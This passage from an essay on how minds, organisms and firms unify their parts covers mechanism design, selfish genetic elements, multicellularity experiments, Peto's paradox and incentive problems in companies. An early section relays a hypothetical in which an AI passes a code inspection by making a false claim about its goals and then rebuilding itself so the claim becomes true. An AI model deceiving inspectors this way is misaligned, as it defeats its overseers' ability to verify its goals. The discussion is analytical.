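One such procedure works for the buyer and seller above. Both report their values, and whoever reports the higher value gets the object. Whether or not it changes hands, the buyer pays the seller 25 + r²/200 − s²/200 dollars, where r is her reported value and s is his. If the total is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer whose true value is V expects to gain Vr/100 − r²/200, apart from terms she can't affect. This is highest when r equals V, so she does best to report honestly, and the same is true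 of the seller. But a buyer who has no use for the object pays $8.33 on average and never receives it, so she would leave if she could. A part that can't leave might still withhold effort or sabotage the plan, like the part of a person that dreads work, and then the agent has to offer it something.

Another difference is that the parts of a mind have no money, and credits in an internal market can replace it only if the parts want them. This doesn't always make agreement harder. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) found that efficient trade is usually possible without the assumption that money always has the same value, provided that people's utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information. The parts of one agent also learn from much the same experience, so their knowledge is unlikely to be independent. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*,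 cites work by McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the result depends on how information is distributed. If one part's knowledge is a clue to another's, the agent can check their reports against each other.

The theorems matter least when parts can read one another's states, because the agent then doesn't have to ask them what they want. A commenter on Ngo's proposal described a way for separate AIs to achieve this, which he credited to Tim Freeman. An AI proves what code it runs by letting both sides watch its replacement being built, then shuts down and hands its resources to the replacement. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, which a large neural network doesn't have.

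He also noted that an AI might pass the inspection by falsely claiming that it gets very angry without cake, then rebuilding itself so that the claim is true. The commenter suggested judging each AI by its training history instead, and expected a superintelligence to guess another's original goals fairly well. Ngo was doubtful, because an AI that is better at detecting lies will face others that are better at telling them. This is a serious problem for rival AIs, but less so for the parts of one agent if its designer has kept records of how each part developed.

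A designer who can rewrite the parts, as Wolpert and Tumer could, doesn't need them to be honest. Training might do something similar by adjusting every part of a network towards one objective. In both cases the parts merge because something with power over them changes their goals, whereas Harsanyi's members keep theirs.

Between these extremes, Ngo came to think that mergers depend more on how legible the parties' goals are than on whether the parties maximise expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because each has something close to an explicit goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they reduced each country's messy interests to the simpler interests of its rulers. But a royal marriage merges only the goals of the people who negotiate it, and the towns and nobles beneath them can go on pursuing their own. The commenter who had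 described the replacement scheme worried that the advantage of legible goals would push humans, and AIs aligned with them, to simplify their goals to join winning coalitions before they understood what they really wanted. Ngo hoped they would coordinate to resist this pressure, since few agents want simpler goals for their own sake.

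## Evidence from organisms: how conflict among genes and cells is limited

The parts of living things have merged more thoroughly than companies or kingdoms usually do. The distant ancestors of the cells in a human body lived and reproduced on their own. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes several such mergers, in which units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Self-copying molecules joined to form chromosomes, bacteria combined into the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells formed bodies. Biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality.

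To compare organisms with the four positions, we can treat the number of copies a gene or cell leaves as its local utility, and the number of offspring the organism leaves as world utility. Natural selection preserves whatever increases the number of copies, so this comparison doesn't require genes or cells to want anything. Before the transition to multicellular life, selection favours the cells that multiply fastest. Afterwards it can favour a skin cell that dies on schedule, because bodies with such cells leave more offspring.

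### What stops a part from gaining at the whole's expense

Most animals and plants start life as a single cell, so all their cells have nearly the same genes. A skin cell that dies for the body helps the egg or sperm cells pass on copies of its genes. The single-cell start also isolates cheats, which are cells that benefit from a group without contributing to it. Suppose 10% of the cells in a population are cheats. If cells form bodies by gathering at random, nearly every body contains a few cheats and many cooperators for them to exploit. If each body grows from one cell, 10% of bodies consist entirely of cheats, which do badly because they have no cooperators to exploit. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, a study of social amoebae, notes that multicellular life has evolved more than 20 times, and that in most cases the bodies grew from one cell or were otherwise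 clonal.

The fair division of chromosomes limits conflict among genes in a similar way. Most animals have two copies of each chromosome and put one of them into each egg or sperm. Each copy normally has a 50% chance of being included. A gene can therefore spread only by helping the organism have more offspring, not by getting into more eggs or sperm than its counterpart on the other copy. Nobody designed this arrangement, but it is very close to the alignment that Wolpert and Tumer wanted from their payoffs.

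Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, known as the germ line, early in development. A mutant liver cell may outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants die with the body, so selection can't improve its lineage for long. Plants generally form their reproductive cells much later, so an early germ line helps limit conflict among cells but isn't essential.

Where these arrangements fail, organisms rely on policing. Damaged cells destroy themselves, immune cells kill some tumour cells, and some genes silence others. Honeybee workers police their colony by eating eggs laid by other workers. Policing reduces what a cheat can gain, but it uses resources, and the genes, cells or workers that do it may have interests of their own.

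### A gene that biases its own inheritance

Some genes escape the fair division of chromosomes. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such an element as a stretch of DNA that can increase its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is worse off. A well-known example is the mouse t-haplotype, a block of genes that mice inherit together. A male with one copy typically passes it to more than 90% of his offspring instead of half, because it disables sperm that lack it. A female with one copy passes it to about half of hers. Many versions kill any embryo that inherits two copies.

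A gene like this can do a lot of damage and still persist. Suppose males with one copy pass it on 90% of the time, embryos with two copies die, and the gene has no other effects. It spreads until two-thirds of adults have one copy. At that point 60% of sperm carry it (two-thirds of 90%), along with a third of eggs, so a fifth of embryos inherit two copies and die. Two-thirds of the survivors have one copy, so the gene stays at the same frequency. The t-haplotype is much rarer in wild mice than this simple calculation predicts, so something else must hold it back.

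The t-haplotype is the kind of part that Tivy's argument requires, because it gains while the whole loses. But such conflict need not break up the whole. A mouse with the t-haplotype still feeds, fights and mates as one animal, because the t-haplotype benefits only if the mouse survives to breed.

### The parliament of genes

In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why such genes don't do more harm. A gene that damages the organism for its own benefit also makes almost every other gene in it less likely to be passed on. Those other genes are far more numerous, so a mutation that suppresses the harmful gene is likely to arise among them and spread. Leigh called them a "parliament of genes".

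Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this should happen. They considered genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. With one set of values from their model, an animal that would otherwise have ten offspring has 30% fewer because of the distorter, which reaches 80% of them. Suppressing the distorter reduces the number of offspring by 10%.

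| | Offspring | Copies of the distorter passed on | Copies of an ordinary gene passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distorter | 10 | – | 5 |
| Active distorter | 7 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Suppressed distorter | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The distorter spreads at first because it leaves 5.6 copies, while a fair gene would leave five. But a suppressor elsewhere in the genome also spreads, because it leaves 4.5 copies instead of 3.5. The distorter then leaves fewer copies than a fair gene and dies out.

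In general, a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's offspring by less than the distorter does. A weak distorter that reduced them by only 5% would survive here, since suppressing it would do more harm than tolerating it. But mutant distorters that bias inheritance more strongly tend to replace weaker ones, up to a point, and they often do enough harm for a suppressor to spread. Scott and West also found that selection generally eliminates strong distorters faster than weak ones.

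Their model also allows for distorters that keep appearing. They use Leigh's term "cabal" for all the genes that would gain from distorting a trait in the same direction. If θ is the cabal's share of the genome, k is the strength of each distorter, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is about:

kθ / (1 − θ)

In human females, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome, which gives an average distortion of 1/24 of full strength. For the genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would gain from a surplus of sons, the average distortion is about a thousandth of full strength. Genome size does not affect these averages, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

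Having more parts need not mean more disunity, as long as each group that would gain from breaking the rules is a small minority. Despite its name, the parliament of genes gives little support to the coalition view, because a suppressor spreads when the animals that have it leave more offspring, not through negotiation among genes.

Scott and West exclude from this result genes, such as Segregation Distorter in fruit flies, that gain by sabotaging rival sperm rather than by distorting a trait. The t-haplotype seems to be one of these genes. They argue that such genes have no lasting effect on whether an animal's traits suit it, but a mouse still loses offspring when its embryos die.

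Suppressors do evolve against some of these genes. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 fruit fly strains from a natural population and found widespread suppressors (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*). But according to *Ancient gene drives*, some genes that bias their own inheritance have neither taken over nor succumbed to suppression, and may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

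Genes that suppress selfish genes can also be selfish. In fruit flies, a suppressor called *Nmy* blocks a gene that distorts the sex ratio, and even sperm that don't inherit *Nmy* benefit. In yeast, however, one gene makes a poison that kills spores without the antidote, and *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a suppressor that protects only the spores that inherit it. This suppressor therefore gains an advantage from another gene's poison. plex's plan for a body that punishes defectors faces the same risk of selfishness, but the yeast suppressor still does the organism some good, since more of its spores survive.

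### Cheating among amoebae

Biologists can change how closely related the cells of a body are in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. The amoebae usually live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug that crawls towards heat and light. The front fifth then die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. An amoeba that avoids the stalk leaves more descendants, but if every amoeba avoided it, there would be no stalk.

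*Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011) describes an experiment by Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues on what happens when unrelated amoebae mix. They grew 24 lines, each from a single cell, through 30 rounds of forming stalks and spores. In each round they spread about a million spores together, so any new mutant met many amoebae without its mutation. They then mixed the descendants with the original strain. According to Strassmann's lecture slides, 18 of the 24 lines cheated the original strain, contributing more than their share of the spores. About a third of the evolved clones couldn't form a stalk and spores on their own.

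Strassmann and Queller had found no such extreme cheats among more than 2,000 clones from the wild, where the amoebae in a group are usually close relatives. To measure how often these cheats arise, the team grew another 90 lines for nearly 1,000 generations each, choosing amoebae at random so that selection would neither favour nor remove cheats. None of the lines lost the ability to form stalks and spores. The lines went through roughly 100,000 generations in total without a case, so the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 per generation. The team calculated that at rates this low, a single cell's descendants could divide for 100 generations or more before cheats became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10^30 cells, far more than a blue whale has.

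The experiment had no closely related lines for comparison, and relatedness can affect evolution in other ways. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes an earlier test of eight amoeba strains in populations with high or low relatedness. Different strains did well in each, but cheating did not explain the difference.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, made a more direct comparison using two variants of a fungus, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Every line that could fuse evolved to cooperate less, and these lines produced on average only a third as many spores. The lines that could not fuse kept cooperating. This is strong evidence that a group's structure can determine whether its parts stay cooperative, even when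 they start out with the same tendencies.

### Clusters of yeast and mats of bacteria

Simple multicellularity, the first step towards a body, seems to evolve fairly easily. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, single-celled algae lived with a predator for about 750 generations, and two of the five populations evolved simple multicellular forms, while none of the populations without a predator did.

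Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, tested how large such groups could evolve to be. They used snowflake yeast, whose daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form branching clusters. Every day for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, they let 15 populations grow and kept the clusters that sank fastest, which favoured large ones. All five populations that lived without using oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, and the number of cells per cluster grew from about 100 to about 450,000. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because little oxygen reaches the inside of a large cluster.

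The cells in the large clusters had become longer, and the clusters' branches had tangled together, so a cluster no longer fell apart when one bond between cells broke. The clusters' material went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood. This toughness can only be measured in a cluster, not in a single cell.

The clusters also stayed genetically uniform. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that the cells in a branch all descend from the cell at its base, so when a branch breaks off to found a new cluster, the new generation has passed through a single-cell stage. The yeast's shape therefore limits conflict without any policing. This supports the convergence view, since selection on clusters turned free-living cells into parts of a larger whole. But the cells had very little conflict of interest, so the experiment is better evidence of how a whole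 can grow than of how it can suppress conflict among its parts.

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, started with mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that produce a glue. The glue holds the cells together in a mat on the surface of a broth, where they get more oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so cheats that make none soon multiply within the mat until it collapses.

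The researchers gave the cheats a role in reproduction, as a simple germ line. Each mat had six days to produce cheats without collapsing. The cheats then went into fresh broth, where they had three days to produce new glue-makers by mutation. One of these glue-makers founded the next mat.

In the first attempt, 120 lines went through this cycle on their own, and all were extinct by the sixth generation. In the second, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight, and whenever a line failed, a surviving line from the same population replaced it. After ten generations, the lines were better than their ancestors at producing new mats, even though each mat contained fewer cells. In the most successful line, mutations had created a genetic switch that turned glue production on and off, so the line no longer depended on a chance mutation at each stage.

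For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which they discarded the cheats and founded every stage with glue-makers. Those lines also improved, but their individual cells grew better too, and that was enough to explain the improvement.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that in the first version, a line's success had become "decoupled" from the success of its cells. That wording may go too far. They measured the cells' success by the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over the full nine-day cycle, a cell leaves no descendants unless its line survives, so the cells gave up only short-term growth. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the same researchers, discusses the limits of the decoupling metaphor.

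The result also depended on keeping the lines apart. In a follow-up study, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the three-day stage. This favoured fast-growing cells and made the groups less successful.

These experiments support the convergence view, provided that successful lines can replace failed ones. Selection made the lines more unified under that condition, but they all died out when each line was on its own. A singleton has no rivals, so it couldn't count on this process.

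### Cancer and body size

Cancer rates are one test of whether larger bodies are less unified. Each time a cell divides, it may acquire a mutation that helps it escape the controls on its growth, and larger and longer-lived animals have more cell divisions. The epidemiologist Richard Peto wondered why humans don't get vastly more cancer than mice, since humans have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*).

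Suppose 10% of mice get cancer during their lives. If human cells had the same lifetime risk as mouse cells, a person's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.9^1000, or less than one in 10^45. For people to have the same risk as mice, each human cell would have to be about 1,000 times safer than a mouse cell over a lifetime, and about 30,000 times safer per year.

The largest early test, *Cancer risk across mammals* (Orsolya Vincze and colleagues, 2022), used zoo records. According to *Peto's paradox revisited*, it covered more than 100,000 animals from 191 species and found no relationship between cancer and either body size or adult life expectancy. Diet seemed to matter more, since carnivores were the most likely to die of cancer. A smaller study of 29 species, *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*, also found no link with size or lifespan.

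Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, disagreed. They studied the four main classes of land vertebrates and found that larger species do get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that this misunderstands the paradox, because Peto predicted that risk should rise in line with the number of cells. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise argued that a small increase does not resolve the paradox. If 1,000 times as many cells raised the risk from 10% to 15%, size would matter, but the increase would still be far smaller than predicted. The exact trend remains uncertain, and Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, warn that the usual statistical methods often fail to account for this uncertainty properly.

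The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Butler and colleagues found that as birds and mammals evolved different sizes, they also evolved better control over cell growth, which let some species become large without the cancer their size would otherwise have brought. So a large animal can still be unified, contrary to what a simple version of the no-unity view might predict.

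Within a species, however, larger size increases cancer risk. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and Vincze and colleagues report the same pattern in dogs. The likely reason is that members of a species have similar defences against cancer, but larger members have more cells to control. Whales and elephants have better defences because, over many generations, large animals with poor defences left fewer offspring. An agent that grew very large within a single lifetime would be more like a tall person than a whale, unless it could improve its defences as it grew.

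Even the best defences are incomplete. Selection does little to prevent cancers that appear after an animal has finished reproducing, and a few tumours outlive their hosts by spreading to other animals. Tasmanian devils, for example, pass tumour cells to one another by biting.

The body can also police a cell without killing it. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Michael Levin gave embryos of the frog *Xenopus* genes that cause cancer, and tumour-like growths formed. The cells there had an abnormal voltage across their membranes even before the growths were visible. When the researchers added ion channels that moved the voltage back towards normal, fewer growths formed, although the cells had still received the cancer genes. The National Research Council's *IDR Team Summary 8* (2015), a workshop record, also mentions tumour cells that returned to normal behaviour in the right surroundings. These results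 suggest that some tumour cells no longer follow the body's signals but can be made to behave normally again. This fits Levin's view that such signals bind cells into a whole. However, some growths still formed in the frog experiment, and a fast-growing tumour in an adult may be much harder to return to normal.

### How the first whole could form

Selection among bodies explains why bodies become better organised, but it can't explain the first body, because there were no others to select from. *Design for an Individual*, by Richard Watson, Michael Levin and Chris Buckley, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. They argue that relatedness doesn't solve it, because theories of relatedness predict how cells will behave given which other cells they meet, but don't explain how life cycles that bring relatives together arose. Also, the parts that formed chromosomes and complex cells were not relatives.

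One solution is that the environment supplied the first groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* uses the example of reeds in a pond. If a separate mat of bacteria grows around each reed, and cells from surviving mats recolonise the reeds where mats have died, selection can act on whole mats before mats have evolved a way to reproduce. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the researchers, rather than the environment, imposed the life cycle. Their results therefore show what selection on groups can achieve, but not how it begins without such intervention.

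Watson and colleagues propose that parts can also become organised from below, by a process that resembles learning. A neural network learns by strengthening some connections and weakening others, and each connection can adjust using only local information. Similarly, selection can change which cells stick together, which exchange signals, and how they respond, even if it acts only on individual cells.

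They think a new individual requires relationships between its parts that produce more than the sum of the parts' separate contributions. Suppose a pair of cells scores 1 if one becomes a stalk and the other a spore, and 0 if both become the same. We can't explain these scores by giving a stalk a fixed value, because if the first stalk adds 1, the second should add another 1, yet two stalks score 0. The cells need a rule that connects them, such as "become whatever your neighbour is not". On this view, a collection of parts becomes an individual when the relationships between them can carry out tasks like this.

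The proposal is a hypothesis, and models provide much of its support. In *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, Tissot, Levin and colleagues simulated simple units that could each take one of two actions to reduce their stress. When feedback synchronised the units' responses, groups of them quite suddenly began to respond to outside stress as if they were single units, and they solved problems better. This shows that a collective can start to act as one without a leader or a designer, but synchronised parts may still gain by acting out of time with the others.

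Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, show that unrelated organisms can merge and still have some conflicting interests. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They can no longer survive alone, and they reach the next generation only if their host reproduces, so they nearly always gain when the host does well. But most plants and animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, so the mitochondrial genes that make some flowering plants male-sterile lose nothing when the plant makes no pollen. Genes in the cell nucleus are also passed on through pollen, and some have evolved to restore the plant's fertility.

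## Evidence from firms: what local incentives do inside an organisation

A firm's employees are mostly unrelated and can resign, unlike the cells of a body, which are close relatives and can't leave. Many employees care about the firm's profit only as far as it affects their own jobs. If a firm can still act as a single agent, then parts don't need shared genes to form one.

### Why firms use orders instead of prices

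Economists in the 1930s described an economy that works by itself, with prices drawing labour and materials to wherever people value them most. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that prices don't do this inside a company. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* (2017) gives the example of an employee who moves to another division because a manager orders him to, not because it offers higher wages.

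Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and enforce contracts. It is often cheaper to pay people a wage and tell them what to do. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market. Where markets are cheap to use, work can stay outside firms. In the Lancashire cotton industry, for example, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit.

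So a firm partly shields the work inside it from local prices. Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor reports large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside organisations. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes this passage and adds that a company may hire its cleaners through the market, but the cleaning contractor doesn't use an auction to assign floors to its staff.

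Employees still have their own interests when they follow orders, though. They can choose how hard to work and what to tell the boss.

### Partners who share what they produce

The economist Bengt Holmström studied what happens when nobody can observe how hard anyone else works. Suppose n partners each choose an effort, e, which costs them e²/2. Their output is the sum of their efforts, and they share it equally.

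An extra unit of effort always adds one unit of output. The cost of a little more effort is e per unit, so the efficient level is e = 1, where the extra cost equals the extra output. But each partner receives only 1/n of what he adds, so he stops at e = 1/n. The total surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort, is then:

n × 1/n − n × (1/n)²/2 = 1 − 1/(2n)

If everyone supplied the efficient effort, it would be n × (1 − ½) = n/2.

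| Partners | Effort each supplies | Total surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

The partnership's total surplus never reaches 1, however many partners join. Each of the ten partners would do better alone, with a surplus of 0.5 instead of 0.095. Such a partnership makes sense only if working together adds something that the example leaves out, or if the partners can monitor one another.

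No rule that pays out exactly what the partners produce can solve the problem, even if the shares are unequal. Border (2004) gives a full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's theorem. An example with ten partners, who each supply an effort of 1 and together produce 10, shows the proof's main idea. If one partner cuts his effort to 0.9, he saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, so his pay must fall by at least that much to deter him. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule has to cut each partner's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.95 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1 and the rule must pay out all of the remaining 9.9, so it can't deter everyone.

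An outside owner can get everyone to work fully because she doesn't have to pay out everything. Suppose she promises each of ten workers 0.6 if output reaches 10, and nothing if it falls short. A worker who expects the others to supply full effort gains 0.1 by doing the same and can't gain anything by supplying less. All ten work, and the owner keeps 4. The workers would struggle to run this scheme themselves, because after a small shortfall they would have to destroy 9.9 units of output they would rather share. Holmström (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

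The owner's scheme also has problems. If each worker expects the others to do nothing, he does nothing too, since he can't reach the target alone. Luck also matters in real firms. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) gives the example of a competitor's product release, which can reduce a team's revenue even when it has done good work. The owner also gains if the team narrowly fails, because she then keeps 9.9 instead of 4, so she could secretly pay one worker 1 to slack and still come out well ahead. She is also part of the firm, and her local utility can conflict with the firm's total surplus.

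If she could see what each worker produced, she could pay for it, which in this example would be the same as giving everyone a difference payoff. Some firms can measure individual output fairly well, but they still have to decide how pay should depend on it.

### Fruit pickers who held back

Suppose a farm pays each of ten pickers $10 an hour times the ratio of her output to the group's average. If everyone picks ten kilos in an hour, everyone earns $10. If one picker picks 11 kilos, the average rises to 10.1. She then earns $10.89 and the other nine earn $9.90 each, so her extra 89 cents comes entirely out of their pay.

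A farm might have a good reason to make such comparisons. If the crop is thin, everybody picks less, and the group's average lets the farm allow for this. Holmström's 1982 paper found that competition among workers is useful only for extracting this kind of information.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used a fruit farm's personnel records to compare piece rates with relative pay, under which one worker's effort reduces other workers' pay. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates. Under relative pay, workers partly took account of the harm they did to others by working harder, especially alongside friends. Friendships made no difference to productivity under piece rates.

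The pickers held back only when they could watch one another. This rules out pure altruism, because someone who cared about her friends for their own sake would also hold back when they couldn't see her. The pickers behaved more like a coalition enforcing its own agreement at the farm's expense. Cooperation among the parts of a firm can therefore make the firm less unified. Piece rates removed the pickers' reason to hold back without requiring them to care more about the farm.

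### Salespeople who moved their deals

Piece rates suit fruit picking because a kilo of fruit is worth about as much one day as the next. Software deals are more complicated. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studies a leading software company whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter.

Suppose a salesman earns 5% commission on his first $1 million of sales each quarter and 15% after that. He has sold $800,000 and could now close another deal for $350,000, which would earn him $32,500. If he expects to pass $1 million next quarter even without this deal, closing it then would earn him $52,500. He may be tempted to offer the customer an extra 10% off to wait. The discount would cost the company $35,000, but he would still earn $47,250, which is $14,750 more than if he closed the deal now.

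Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), a blog post about Larkin's study, reports that the study covered 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much extra discount salespeople gave when the timing benefited them, and found that this gaming cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. This figure measures only the loss from the distortion, and the pay scheme may also have attracted better salespeople or made them work harder.

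Managers can also use their subordinates for their own benefit. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, analysed records from 244 firms. A sales manager just short of her own quota has a reason to keep a weak salesperson who might still bring in a few deals, even if the firm would gain by replacing him. Benson estimated that managers' interest in meeting their quotas explained 13–15% of the cases in which they kept poor performers or adjusted their quotas. So a conflict at one level of a firm can change the incentives at the level below.

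### Influence costs

Holmström came across a different problem in his first job. The Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, which had 20 to 30 factories, hired him to run a planning model to guide its top managers' investment decisions. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he recalled that factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him so that the model would favour their plans. He came to doubt the data and suggested abandoning the project.

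The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied influence costs, the losses that arise when employees try to sway decisions in their own favour. This can happen even if nobody is fooled. Suppose headquarters knows that every factory overstates its prospects by 20%, and reduces every forecast accordingly. An honest factory would then lose out, so every manager spends time preparing an inflated forecast, even though headquarters makes the same decisions as it would if all the forecasts were honest.

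Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, describe a model by Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts in which managers lobby in vain to stop headquarters from shrinking their divisions. The problem is worse in divisions with poor prospects. In Scharfstein and Stein's own model, managers of weak divisions also lobby more, because they give up less by neglecting their productive work. For example, if an hour of lobbying is worth $30 to any manager, and an hour of productive work is worth $50 to the manager of a strong division but $20 to the manager of a weak one, only the manager of the weak division will lobby.

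In their model, managers can raise their bargaining power by making themselves attractive to other employers, or by keeping accounts so confusing that nobody else could take over. The chief executive then has to give them something to stay. Outside investors would prefer her to pay cash, but she is self-interested too, and may lose less by giving a weak division too much of the investment budget. This is close to Tivy's claim that factions capture the people who are supposed to control them, except that the firm survives but invests badly.

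### Oil money in unrelated businesses

How a company divides its investment is one of the few internal decisions that outsiders can observe. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) found that when the price of oil fell in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their other businesses significantly compared with the median for each industry. Cheaper oil should not by itself be a reason for a company to invest less than its competitors in, say, a chemical plant that is as promising as before. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

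Lamont concluded that the finances of a corporation's parts depend on one another. In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, Schnure (1997) objected that most of Lamont's 26 companies were not short of money. Cash flow rose at six of them. Another seven cut total investment by far more than their cash flow fell, and one increased total investment. Only the other 12 behaved in a way consistent with a cash shortage. Together the 26 companies held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25% more than a year earlier, and more than half of them bought back their own shares.

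These figures are strong evidence against a general shortage of cash, but they don't explain why the non-oil units cut back more than others in their industries. Headquarters may have tolerated weak projects while oil profits were high and then become stricter. In that case the companies acted as single agents when they pooled their money, but not when they decided how to divide it among their businesses.

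In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein looked for the same kind of favouritism by comparing the divisions of 165 conglomerates in 1979 with independent companies in the same industries. Divisions tended to invest less than their independent peers in industries with good investment opportunities, and more in industries with poor ones. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned little of the company, as the theory of misaligned chief executives predicts.

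Later research made this evidence less clear. *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2006) reviews studies from the 1990s that found that conglomerates were worth less than comparable collections of specialised firms, by 13–15% in one case. Early researchers blamed poor allocation of money between divisions. But firms may diversify because they are running out of good opportunities in their original industry, and Maksimovic and Phillips report that this self-selection can explain both the lower value and the pattern of investment. The data were also poor. One study found that the standard database assigned over 80% of business segments to an industry that wasn't their largest. The evidence that politics between divisions harms firms is therefore weaker than the evidence about salespeople, whose individual deals Larkin could observe.

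### Why firms weaken incentives on purpose

At Ahlstrom, Holmström tried to solve the investment problem by charging factories for borrowing, at a price set partly by something like a market, but he later called this a failure. After 25 years of research, he concluded that bringing the market inside the firm is generally a mistake, and that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives. His experience is a reason for caution about Ngo's proposal to run a coalition through internal markets and auctions, at least if the bidders care about more than their credits.

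*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained why strong incentives can do harm. Most jobs involve several tasks, and the firm can measure some of them much better than others. In the main version of their model, the burden of work depends only on an employee's total effort, so a reward for one task draws his attention away from the rest.

Suppose an employee is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary, and divides them between selling, which the firm can measure, and looking after existing customers, which it can't. If he spends s hours on selling and c hours on customers, the firm gains 10√s + 10√c. His pay is the same however he divides his time and he has no preference between the tasks, so he follows his manager's request to spend four hours on each, and the firm gains 40. If the firm adds even a tiny commission on sales, he ignores the request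 and spends all eight hours selling because that earns him more, and the firm's gain falls to about 28.

Holmström's real example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. He also warned that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude, and something similar happened among the fruit pickers. A fixed salary avoids these distortions, but it works only if employees have some other reason to do the job well.

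### Alignment without payment

Many people have reasons besides pay to work well. Ashraf and Bandiera (2016), in *Pro-Social Motivation and the Design of Incentives*, cite theory and surveys suggesting that people who choose public service jobs care more about helping others, and that these jobs tend to offer weaker financial incentives. A private firm can also hire people who already care about its work, and then rely less on pay to motivate them. But Ashraf and Bandiera point out that the pattern in public service doesn't show that weak incentives are best for such people.

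Recognition can matter even to salespeople who work on commission. In *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, Larkin studied a software company that admitted the top 10% of its salespeople to a club each year. Winners got no money, but the chief executive named them in a company-wide email, and their business cards carried a gold star. Because salespeople knew how close they were to qualifying, Larkin could use the commission scheme to estimate that membership was worth about $30,000 to them. A salesperson who changes the timing of a deal to win the star may still be gaming the system, even though the prize isn't money.

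Friendship can also affect work without any link to pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) found that a worker was more productive alongside friends more able than she was, and less productive alongside less able friends. Friends seem to move towards a shared pace, which helps the firm only when that pace is high. Ashraf and Bandiera (2018), in a review of social incentives, note that bosses may favour their own group in ways that harm the organisation, and that financial incentives can reduce this bias.

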